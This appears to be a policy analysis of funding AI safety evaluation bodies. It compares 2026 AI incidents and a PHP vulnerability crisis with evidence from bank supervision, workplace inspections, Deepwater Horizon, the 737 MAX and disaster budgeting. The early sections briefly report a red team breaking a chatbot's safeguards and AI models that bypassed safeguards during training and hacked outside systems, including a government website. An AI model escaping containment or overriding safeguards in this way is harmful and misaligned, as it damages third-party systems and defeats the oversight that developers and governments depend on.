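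UK AISI probably benefits from its size. The Star reported in May that the institute's red team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Finding such weaknesses in one model after another takes many hours of skilled work. More staff would most plausibly have helped CAISI here. The British institute also has better connections. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, so its findings can reach people able to act on them.

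In September, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK pre-release testing. The decision caused concern in Whitehall and at the institute, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The institute's size did not help, because extra evaluators could not have made up for the lost access. A legal right to test the model might have secured that access, if Britain could enforce it against an American company.

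### Accidents in testing and the PHP flaws

By autumn, testing itself had caused incidents, including the one UK AISI disclosed in August. According to The Straits Times, it emerged in September that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. Anthropic's models also caused security incidents during testing.

In these cases, the models reached systems outside the tests. Security engineers to isolate and watch the tests would have been more useful than extra evaluators. Hiring more evaluators alone would not have helped, since more tests create more opportunities for an escape, and UK AISI had an incident despite being one of the best-staffed public bodies in the field. For the companies' incidents, outside inspectors with the authority to check how developers contain their models might have caught some weaknesses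 in advance. The American government chose a lighter approach in September, when Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact.

In October the danger came from critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that roughly 70% of websites use. An attacker could use the flaws to take over a web server without a password. The security company Calif found them in August with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI paid for, and Google's security company Wiz later found them independently, according to Khaleej Times' *Websites go dark as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026). The companies told PHP's developers privately, who began preparing a fix.

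On 20 October Calif accidentally published a video demonstrating an attack, and PHP's developers released their fix the next day, a day earlier than planned, according to Hindustan Times' *AI-powered hackers exploit PHP flaw as Europe takes government websites offline*. The NSA told organisations to patch at once or disconnect. Before the fix was ready, many organisations could protect themselves only by shutting down. The Dutch digital identity service went offline on 21 October (some later reports give the 22nd), as did the Paris police website. So did Denmark's national platform for communication between schools and parents, according to Geo News' *Critical PHP flaw ‘PHP2Shell' triggers global website shutdowns as fix goes live* (2026).

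NDTV Profit's *Government Websites Go Offline In Europe After Critical PHP Flaws Uncovered* noted that many of these shutdowns were precautions rather than responses to successful attacks. Accounts of actual attacks conflict. The technology chief of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, said attacks had begun before the fix came out, while the head of the PHP Foundation said that afternoon that there was no evidence of working attack code.

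GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt at UK AISI's Zero Energy network. Searching source code is a different task from breaking into a network, and Calif's researchers were guiding the model. Still, the two results show that a model can fail an evaluation body's hardest hacking test and yet help people find a flaw that affects much of the internet. A wider range of tests might have revealed more of this ability. It would not have prevented the emergency, which began when people leaked details of a flaw they were trying to fix.

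In October, national cyber agencies issued clear advice within about a day of the leak, and France's agency got local government sites taken down. These agencies already had the contacts and authority to do so. The repair was slower, taking about two months from Calif's discovery. More programmers working on PHP might have shortened it, but hiring them is a separate expense from hiring people to test AI models.

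On 24 October, three days after the shutdowns, the British government announced its extra £120 million for UK AISI. The testing incidents of the preceding months are more likely to have influenced the decision than the PHP flaws, because the money came in a budget package that officials must have been preparing for some time. The same package paid for AI tools to find vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, which would do more about flaws like those in PHP than additional model testing would.

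## What has understaffed oversight cost in other fields?

In the AI events of 2026, missing access and unclear authority usually did more visible damage than a shortage of staff. But those events cover only eight months, and nobody can test how better-funded agencies would have handled them. Banking, workplace safety, offshore drilling and aviation have much longer records. In a few cases, an office move or a lottery left some companies with less oversight than others, and researchers could measure the effect.

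### A bank supervisor that lost its staff

In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised America's savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and lent mostly for homes. In September 1983, the regional bank for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas. The relocation packages were small, and 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned, including its chief. Most of the remaining eleven were clerks or junior assistants. That left two field supervisors for almost 500 thrifts, according to *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018). Later in the decade, a supervisor normally handled no more than three thrifts.

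Supervisors usually spend more time on risky banks, so a simple comparison can make supervision look useless or harmful. The Dallas move avoids this problem because it had nothing to do with the condition of the thrifts. Texas politicians had wanted the office since the 1950s, and the official reason for the move was Dallas's better transport links. Federally chartered thrifts also followed the same rules in every district, which let Kandrac and Schlusche separate the effect of supervision from that of regulation. They took the change in the district's thrifts after the move and subtracted the change in thrifts elsewhere over the same period, a method known as difference-in-differences. They also adjusted for local economic conditions and each thrift's size and finances.

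Examinations in the district fell by 28% after the move, while the national average held steady. The real decline was larger, because most of the remaining examinations lasted part of a day instead of several. Rebuilding took more than two years. The White House budget office ordered staff cuts at the end of 1983, and the district needed an exemption to recruit more examiners.

Congress had recently allowed thrifts to put more money into commercial property and construction, which were riskier than home loans. After the move, thrifts in the district raised the share of their assets in these investments by about 3.5 percentage points more than thrifts elsewhere, averaged over the period, and the gap was more than 7 points by the end of 1985. Thrifts in the district also grew 15% to 21% faster. Accounting devices made their reported capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, appear to improve.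 Without those devices, it fell by about one percentage point of assets relative to thrifts elsewhere. Since the average thrift's net worth was about 3.5% of its assets, even modest losses on the new loans could make it insolvent.

Falling oil prices do not easily explain the increase in risk-taking, although oil mattered a great deal to Texas and Louisiana. Thrifts in Arkansas also took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, which had a different supervisor, though neither state produced much oil. Similar commercial banks in the Dallas district, which other agencies supervised, showed no such change. The increase in risk-taking stopped in early 1986, when the other eleven districts lent Dallas about 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks, and oil prices cannot easily account for that timing.

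Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the loss of supervision caused about 24 additional failures, which cost the government's insurance fund $5.4 billion, or more than $10 billion in 2018 prices. They made this rough estimate by applying the relationship between risky assets and failure in other districts to the extra risk in this one, then multiplying the result by the average cost of a failure in the district. The estimate excludes the extra cost of thrifts that would have failed anyway but stayed open too long. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), the version published in a finance journal, also concludes that reduced oversight led to more risk-taking, a higher chance of failure and costlier delays.

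Dividing $5.4 billion by the 37 people who left gives about $146 million each, but this is a poor guide to the value of hiring one more supervisor. The district lost nearly everyone at once, just as thrifts had gained new ways to gamble with government-insured deposits. The study cannot show what would have happened if the division had shrunk from 48 people to 40, or grown to 60.

### What one more inspection achieves

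Workplace safety offers evidence on smaller changes. Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety regulator randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar firms that the regulator had not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) said the reduction lasted at least five years, the longest period the team studied. The researchers counted insurance claims rather than relying on firms' own injury logs, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which can raise the number of recorded injuries even when a workplace becomes safer.

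The study is not quite a randomised trial because the researchers could not see the full list from which the regulator drew its sample. They had to pick comparison firms by matching industry, region and size, so the U.S. Department of Labor's review of the study rated the causal evidence as moderate.

A later study by the same three researchers used a real lottery. It covered 13,251 unusually hazardous workplaces that were eligible for random inspection by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* reports that an inspection reduced serious injuries by about 4%, or 0.8 injuries per workplace, over roughly four years. The result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p=0.07). About a quarter of the workplaces that lost the lottery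 were inspected within three years anyway, which makes the measured effect smaller than the true one. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), a further analysis of OSHA's random inspections, estimates that an inspection reduced serious injuries by 2.4, or 9%, over five years.

An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so the agency spent only $1,400 to $4,300 to prevent one serious injury, depending on which estimate is right. That doesn't count what employers spent on repairs. But Johnson and colleagues also found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections if it had sent inspectors where they would do the most good.

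Targeting mattered even more in an Indian experiment. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*) worked with an environmental regulator to double the rate of inspections at some industrial plants, and required it to assign the extra inspections at random. The plants complied only slightly better, which the researchers attribute to poor targeting. When the regulator chose for itself, it visited half of all plants less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. According to the researchers' model, inspections that the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted.

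### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped from BP's Macondo well. The regulator, the Interior Department's Minerals Management Service (MMS), had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, or one for every 54, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Report to Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar* (2010). On the Pacific coast it had one inspector for every five facilities.

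*Supplemental Information Regarding Federal Regulation of Deepwater Drilling* (2010), a memo by the Democratic staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, gives slightly different figures of 60 inspectors for almost 4,000 facilities. The number of inspectors had barely changed since 1985, while the number of producing deepwater wells had risen from 65 to 602. Two months before the explosion, the Interior Department had requested funding for six more inspectors.

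The staff shortage that affected the Macondo well most directly was in the offices that reviewed permits. In the New Orleans district, requests to modify permits rose by 71% between 2005 and 2009, to 2,136 a year. In April 2010 BP asked to set the cement plug that would temporarily seal the well 3,300 feet below the seabed, although MMS rules normally allowed no more than 1,000 feet. An official spoke to the company and approved the request in less than 90 minutes. The presidential commission on the disaster could not establish what, if anything, he had done to check that the change was safe.

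The National Commission concluded that even with the resources and political support to write better rules, MMS would have lacked people trained to enforce them (*Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure*, 2011). The U.S. Department of the Interior found that almost half of the inspectors it surveyed thought their training was insufficient. Some relied on company staff to explain the equipment they were inspecting.

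MMS also lacked the expertise to take over once the well had blown out. One federal employee told the commission's staff that the industry had ten times as much expertise in deepwater containment as the agency, according to Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010). When senior Interior officials asked two inspectors what they would do if the government took charge of containing the spill, both said they would hire a major oil company. The department struggled to recruit better-qualified people because oil companies paid more.

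In *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly*, the commission's co-chairs (Graham and Reilly, 2011) traced most of the mistakes to poor management at BP and its contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. The crew misread a pressure test that would have revealed the faulty cement, and no federal rule required the test or specified how to do it. MMS also collected the government's income from offshore leases, and politicians and companies pressed it to put revenue and quick permits ahead of safety.

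MMS had failed to act on warnings about blowout preventers, the devices meant to seal a well in an emergency. Between 2001 and 2004 it received several reports that cast doubt on them. One recommended a second set of blades for cutting the drill pipe, but MMS did not require one. Its penalties were also weak, with a maximum fine of $35,000 per violation per day at a time when many operators spent $500,000 to $1 million a day running a facility.

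Better-trained permit reviewers might well have questioned BP's request. Additional platform inspectors would have been much less likely to prevent the blowout, since they had no rule on the pressure test to enforce. However, the lack of rules and the lack of funding are hard to separate completely. The commission found that companies, members of Congress and several administrations had resisted or failed to support both stricter rules and the funding to enforce them.

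### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing employees had done much of the safety certification, under an arrangement that lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorise a manufacturer's staff to act on its behalf.

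An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had about 45 people, compared with roughly 1,500 in Boeing's certification unit. The panel thought delegating certification work to Boeing could be safe with enough FAA involvement. But it found that the FAA had known too little about the MCAS software to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. Different groups had received only fragments of information about the software, so nobody saw how dangerous it was. The panel recommended a review of the office's staffing.

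The House transportation committee's final report of September 2020 put more weight on Boeing's concealment and the FAA's deference to the company. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. In a later settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists.

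With more engineers, the FAA could have followed the design more closely and might have noticed when Boeing made MCAS more powerful late in development. More engineers would have made less difference after the first crash, because staff did analyze the risk and the agency then made the wrong decision. The analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came three months later.

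### Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after its customers withdrew $42 billion. Signature Bank in New York failed two days later. The supervisors of both banks published reviews of their own work that April, and the reviews differ on how much staffing mattered.

In its review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, the Federal Reserve, which had supervised the bank, first blamed the bank's managers for not preparing for rising interest rates or sudden withdrawals. Its supervisors had noticed many of the problems, and the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. But the supervisors did not appreciate how serious the problems were or make the bank fix them fast enough. The Federal Reserve attributed this partly to looser rules after a 2018 law and partly to a policy change that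 led staff to gather more evidence before acting.

The same review noted that the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3% between 2016 and 2022, while banking sector assets grew by 37%. It was probably right to leave this out of its main findings. More examiners could have found more problems, but the 31 already listed were enough to justify stronger action.

Staffing played a larger part at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervised Signature Bank. From 2020, an average of about 40% of the posts for supervising large banks in its New York office were vacant or filled by temporary staff. Examiners finished some reviews of Signature late and never finished others. The FDIC still named poor management at the bank as the root cause of the failure, but conceded that it could have escalated its concerns sooner.

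Those New York posts were already authorised. The FDIC pays its staff out of premiums from banks and does not depend on Congress for annual funding, so its difficulty was finding and keeping people. The number of authorised posts in a budget can therefore greatly overstate how many examiners are at work. The agencies' explanations also call for some caution, because each agency was judging itself and a staff shortage is easier to admit than bad judgement. For the same reason, the Federal Reserve's criticism of its own supervisors is more credible.

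### Madoff and Iraq

In some failures, the overseers had enough staff to find the problem but did not look in the right place or had no authority to look there.

Bernard Madoff ran an enormous Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones, until it collapsed in December 2008. The inspector general of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantive complaints about him since 1992 and had carried out three examinations and two investigations without uncovering the fraud. Two of its offices once examined him at the same time, and neither knew about the other until Madoff told them.

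In 2006 Madoff gave SEC investigators his account number at the clearing house that would have held the shares he claimed to own. Asking the clearing house about the account would have exposed him, and he later said he had expected to be caught, but nobody followed it up. The SEC's inspector general blamed inexperienced staff and badly planned inquiries. One episode does suggest a lack of time. Examiners drafted a request to another regulator for Madoff's trading data but did not send it because the reply would have taken too long to review. Even so, a sixth inquiry by people with the same training would probably have failed like the first five. The SEC needed somebody who understood the trading strategy and would check Madoff's answers with a third party.

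Before 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked the nuclear material and sites that Iraq had declared. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working on enriching uranium for a bomb, partly in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a research centre the inspectors visited. The agency could in principle request a special inspection of other places, but it had not used this power to search for secret sites.

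After the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq, several governments gave them intelligence, and the inspectors uncovered the enrichment programme within months. Doubling the number of inspectors before the war would mostly have doubled how often they checked the same declared material, and would not have exposed the secret factories. More frequent checks would still have had some value, because in August 1990 Iraq began a crash programme to extract weapons-grade uranium from declared reactor fuel, and it would have had less time to do so undetected.

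### How strong is the link between capacity and harm?

Inquiries are a biased sample because governments hold them after disasters. If most regulators are short of staff most of the time, investigators will find a shortage before almost any disaster, whether or not it contributed. A fair test would also include agencies that were just as short of staff and had no disaster.

MMS had about the same number of inspectors in the Gulf of Mexico in 1985 as in 2010, and no blowout on the scale of Macondo occurred in the years between. An official reviewing that record in 2009 could reasonably have concluded that 60 inspectors were enough. The U.S. Department of the Interior wrote afterwards that the accident had challenged 40 years of general belief that the existing oversight was adequate. When disasters are this rare, neither a long period without one nor a single occurrence is strong evidence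 of whether an agency has enough staff.

The bias also works in the other direction, because the record of disasters leaves out most of what a well-staffed agency achieves. When a reviewer turns down a dangerous permit, nobody counts the accident this prevents. The Dallas and workplace studies largely avoid both problems because they include the thrifts that survived and the workplaces where nobody got hurt.

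Those studies therefore deserve more weight than the inquiries. They provide strong evidence that companies take more risks when they lose nearly all their supervisors, and reasonably good evidence that an ordinary inspection prevents some injuries. But they concern frequent events in fields where inspectors already knew what to look for. The evidence that more staff would have prevented any of the disasters is much weaker, though it is strongest for Signature and the Macondo permit. Even in those two cases, the agencies needed people with particular skills whom they had trouble hiring or training, and more staff would have helped only if they had those skills.

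## Why do governments tend to pay after the disaster?

Between 1985 and 2004, the American government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief after natural disasters and $195 million on preparing for them. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) concluded that voters encourage this imbalance by rewarding politicians for relief but not for preparation. Later research disputes whether voters care so little about prevention. Budget rules also favour paying afterwards, whatever voters want.

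### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with votes in 3,141 counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief spending was mostly payments to people with losses, such as farmers whose crops had failed. Preparedness spending included flood control, firefighter training and earthquake planning. They compared each county with itself over time to remove lasting differences between counties, such as party loyalty, and adjusted for national swings at each election.

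When a county's relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there. At that rate, one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect, even when a project started and finished within one presidential term. Only relief paid directly to individuals won votes, not money for public work such as clearing debris. This may explain much of the preparedness result, since 99.6% of preparedness money went to things that whole communities share. However, counties that had backed the president's party received more relief, and although Healy and Malhotra adjusted for past votes, some money may still have gone to counties where support was already rising.

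In *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, Morvan and Paty (2023) studied French mayors who sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. Prevention plans protected town budgets from the cost of disasters, but voters did not reward the mayors for them.

People give a very different answer when researchers ask them directly. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and found that 69% wanted the government to put prevention first, while 20% chose relief. The researchers also described imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention won a governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief.

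Survey respondents gave up nothing by answering as they did, and the sample was not random. But voters also approved 82% of the 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness that Gilens and colleagues examined, compared with 75% of similar referendums in general.

Both sets of findings can be true if voters like prevention but seldom notice it. The survey told people what each governor had done. In a real election, voters whose street stayed dry would notice the prevention work only if they knew the street would otherwise have flooded, whereas anyone who receives a relief cheque knows about it. Healy and Malhotra found no extra reward for larger projects, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but they had no measure of news coverage. One publicised programme did seem to help the governing party. In the late 1990s, Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million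 and involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the governing Democrats' vote share was 1.9 points more favourable in those counties than elsewhere, though other differences between the counties could explain this.

Voters may also distrust the people who would spend the money. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) model politicians whose motives are hidden from voters. Even fully rational voters in the model keep re-electing politicians they know to be spending too little on prevention. Distrust seems to matter less in practice, since Gilens and colleagues' respondents did not find the risk of corruption a compelling reason to prefer relief to prevention.

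### How much does preparation save?

Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparedness spending saved about $15 in later damage. They first checked whether damage fell in counties that had received preparedness money during the previous two election cycles, and found that spending 1% more reduced damage by about 0.105%. Nationally, an extra $6.7 million in spending reduced damage by about $49 million per cycle, or $7.37 for each dollar. They reached the $15 estimate by adding the savings in later cycles, assuming an interest rate of 4% and protection that loses 6% of its value each year.

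The $15 is a rough figure, and the study's margin of error alone gives a range of about $3 to $27. The estimate is probably too high because it applies the 0.105% to damage across the whole country. Most counties received no preparedness money in a typical cycle, so a 1% increase would give them no money and prevent no damage there. But the estimate counts only damage to property and crops, not deaths and injuries. It is also an average over past projects, and the next dollar would probably save less because governments tend to fund the most urgent work first.

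*Mitigation Saves* (National Institute of Building Sciences, 2019) gives a lower figure. It estimated that 23 years of US federal grants for reducing disaster damage cost $27.4 billion and will eventually save $157.9 billion, or about $6 per dollar. The savings range from $3 per dollar for earthquakes and wildfires to $7 for river floods. Adopting the latest building codes saves $11 per dollar, while building beyond the codes, strengthening private buildings, and protecting utilities and transport each save $4.

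The gap between the $15 and $6 estimates is wider when they are compared on similar benefits. Avoided deaths, injuries and trauma make up 43% of the institute's benefits, and Healy and Malhotra counted none of these. Counting only property, the institute's figure is about $2 per dollar. The studies also cover different projects, since the institute left out work that federal agencies carry out themselves, such as the army's flood defences. The institute's savings are largely forecasts, and its members include builders who gain from such work. Together the studies are good evidence that past preparation was worth more than it cost, but not that the return was 15 to 1.

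Neither study provides much evidence on the value of warnings. Healy and Malhotra found that spending on training and emergency planning had no detectable effect on damage, so most of the savings probably came from physical works such as flood control. The National Institute of Building Sciences' longer collection of fact sheets, *Mitigation Saves* (2020), lists the value of government warning systems among its open questions. An AI evaluation body provides warnings rather than physical protection, so these ratios cannot show how much it would save.

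### Who pays, and from which budget

When a government agency pays for prevention, most of the benefit goes to residents, property owners, insurers and businesses, and little of it returns to the agency's budget. A company that protects its own property can receive the benefit itself. In the early 1990s the brewer Anheuser-Busch spent $11 million strengthening a brewery in Los Angeles. According to the National Institute of Building Sciences, that work saved the company $2 billion when an earthquake struck in 1994.

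Yearly budgets make this worse. Congress divides a fixed total among groups of agencies, so more money for one programme usually means less for another in the same bill. A similar ceiling limited what the House bill gave the American AI centre. Stopgap laws also freeze budgets, and a freeze does more harm to a new body that needs to grow than to an established one.

Many of these limits don't apply to emergency spending. From fiscal 2012 to 2021, the law capped most of the spending that Congress approves each year but allowed extra for disaster relief and emergencies. Even money for prevention has often depended on a disaster. Before 1995, most federal grants for reducing future disaster damage went to places that had just had a disaster.

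The way officials value future savings can also make prevention look less worthwhile. The National Institute of Building Sciences questions the 7% yearly discount rate that the White House budget office prescribed. At that rate, avoiding a dollar of damage in 20 years is worth 26 cents today, compared with 55 cents at 3%. The institute calculates its own 6:1 benefit-cost ratio using a rate based on the cost of borrowing.

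### Panic and neglect

Spending often jumps after a disaster and then shrinks, a pattern that public health experts call the cycle of panic and neglect. After the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001, Congress provided more than $900 million in fiscal 2002 to prepare state and local health departments for emergencies. By fiscal 2020, when Covid-19 arrived, the main grant for this work was down to about $675 million. After inflation, that bought only about half as much as the 2002 funding. Some decline was reasonable because health departments needed to buy certain equipment only once, but they have to pay trained staff every year.

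A disaster can also draw money away from other dangers. Federal preparedness spending rose from $1.75 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $3.55 before the 2004 election, according to Healy and Malhotra. Excluding grants to fire departments, which were mostly connected with terrorism, it fell from $1.59 to $0.53. This decline came before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005.

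After Katrina, large sums quickly went to flood defences, including $3.6 billion from Congress. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The polls asked different questions, and people may have worried less because repairs were under way, so interest probably fell by less than the gap between these figures.

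Support for prevention lasted better after Covid-19. Gilens and colleagues repeated their survey in 2023 and found that support for spending more on prevention had fallen by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale, but people still strongly preferred prevention to relief. If their results are right, politicians could keep up preparedness budgets for longer than they usually do without losing votes.

### Coordination and crises in AI

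*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI developers and governments have similar reasons to underinvest. Companies' safety policies focus on preventing harm and include little about how companies, cloud providers and governments would act together if prevention failed. Many people would benefit from such arrangements, but the burden would fall on whoever slowed development, restricted a product or paid for standby capacity, so each has a reason to leave the work to others.

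Uncertainty adds to the problem. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute enough money between them to avoid a climate disaster. When they did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even though they preferred to cooperate. As a remedy, Mengesha proposes a public register of emergency plans, in which companies and agencies would state what they would do in particular scenarios, what would trigger those actions and what resources they would commit. A public authority would then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans.

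This argument draws on theory and other industries rather than on AI spending figures. It applies better to agreements among companies or countries than to the budget of a national evaluation body, which one government can fund without anyone else's consent. Governments could still rely on British or American tests instead of paying for their own.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a report from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding international rules on AI almost impossible at present, but that a serious AI crisis could briefly change that. The report studies the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and Covid-19, and finds that governments responded best where they already had suitable institutions and experts. The financial crisis mostly gave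 more power to existing bodies, such as central banks. During WannaCry, Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre could coordinate the national response because people trusted its technical knowledge.

Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend drafting agreements now and giving AI safety institutes formal crisis duties and the money to carry them out. They concede that many crises do not lead to better rules, and their three cases cannot show how often one does. Governments also sometimes spend money at home without a disaster, as Britain did when it founded its AI institute in 2023, although the October 2026 increase followed months of incidents.

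### The case for waiting

Waiting can be sensible when nobody knows what to fund. GPT-6.2 Astra solved UK AISI's Zero Energy test sooner than the institute expected. If the institute had built ten tests of similar difficulty, they might all have become too easy at once. A crisis can also show that money was not the main problem. Before April 2026, a government might have hired more evaluators and then learned that its cyber defence agency needed access to the model.

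But governments mostly learn from a crisis about the danger that has just occurred. Healy and Malhotra suggest that the United States may have focused too much on airline security after 2001, and in the same years it cut its spending on preparing for natural disasters. Waiting for a disaster can also cost far more than preparing for one. Mengesha argues that learning from failures is a poor method for AI because the harm could be severe and leave little time to respond.

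Protection funded after a disaster may still take decades to finish. After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began a larger programme of levees and other defences. The planned completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still incomplete when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005.

How long a government should wait therefore depends on what it is buying. A test for one kind of attack may soon be out of date, so there is a good argument for building it late. Experienced staff, secure computers and agreements with developers are useful against many threats and take a long time to put in place. Mengesha recommends choosing plans that work in most of a wide range of possible futures, which would favour these general purchases. The argument for waiting is also weaker now than it was in 2023, because the events of 2026 have shown governments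 some of what they lack.

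## How has preparedness been measured elsewhere, and did the scores predict results?

A government that pays to prepare for a disaster needs a way to tell what the money has bought. In other fields, governments and researchers have scored countries on their published plans, rehearsed emergencies, calculated whether banks could survive a recession, and graded drills at nuclear plants. Later events tested most of these measures, and some proved badly misleading.

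### The Global Health Security Index

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index in October 2019, about two months before the world learned of Covid-19. The index scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. For each country, researchers answered 140 questions grouped into 34 indicators and six categories, according to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*. The average score was just over 40 out of 100. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9.

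The index's method suited the United States and Britain. NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Prepared* explains that the researchers deliberately used only public information, and both governments publish many laws, plans and budgets. Most questions were about whether something existed, such as a plan or a laboratory. Exercises made up 13.7% of the response category, according to *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*, or roughly 2% of a country's total score if the six categories counted about equally.

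*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found that countries with higher scores on the index had more Covid-19 deaths per million people in the first half of 2020. The correlation was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relationship and −1 is a perfect opposite. For scores from the World Health Organization's own assessments, it was 0.37. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* noted that most published tests had also concluded that the index failed.

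Much of this odd result came from the data. Covid-19 mostly killed old people, and countries with high scores tend to have older populations. They also record deaths more completely, so a country with weak health services could look safe because its deaths went uncounted. The relationship also changed over time. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) found that in Britain and the major EU countries, high scores correlated with more deaths early in the pandemic (0.52) but with fewer by July 2021 (−0.55).

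Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, corrected for both age and undercounting in 183 countries. They started with excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, as estimated for 2020 and 2021 by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), an American research institute. They then worked out how many people would have died if each age group had died of Covid-19 at the American rate, and divided one number by the other:

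ratio = excess deaths ÷ sum over all age groups of (American Covid-19 death rate × number of people)

A country with 10,000 excess deaths and 20,000 expected deaths would have a ratio of 0.5. Higher scores were correlated with slightly more excess deaths before the age correction (0.11) and with fewer after it (−0.39). Among countries with similar incomes, a score five points higher on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. The world average ratio was 1.79. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, from 2024, reports that the association between preparedness and death rates similarly reversed after corrections for missing data and age.

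The relationship disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues replaced IHME's estimates of deaths with those from the World Health Organization or The Economist. In countries that scored below 40, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times the World Health Organization's. Many of these countries do not record deaths reliably, so all three groups fill the gaps with statistical models. If IHME's model uses features of a country that also raise its score, the model may have produced part of the relationship. Three of the study's eight authors also worked at NTI, which helps to produce the index.

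Even if IHME's figures are correct, a correlation of −0.39 means the index accounted for only about 15% of the differences between countries. It was a particularly poor guide to rich countries. The United States had the highest score, yet 40 of the 57 high-income countries had lower death ratios. According to the PHCC, a public health research centre in New Zealand, higher scores strongly predicted lower excess mortality except on islands, where the two had no meaningful relationship. Islands could close their borders more easily, which probably made other preparations less important.

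The "risk environment" category, which includes government effectiveness, infrastructure and inequality, was the most closely related to deaths (−0.59). It was also the only category that still predicted lower mortality with the other two sets of estimates. The indicators for exercises and emergency operations had no significant relationship with deaths. This is only weak evidence against exercises, because the index mostly records whether a country held one, not how it went.

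*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, The Lancet, 2022) examined how many people in 177 countries caught the virus and how many of those died. The study adjusted infections for factors such as season, altitude and income, and deaths for factors such as age and body weight, then compared both with 12 preparedness indices and a range of health, political and social measures. None of the preparedness indices had a meaningful relationship with either outcome.

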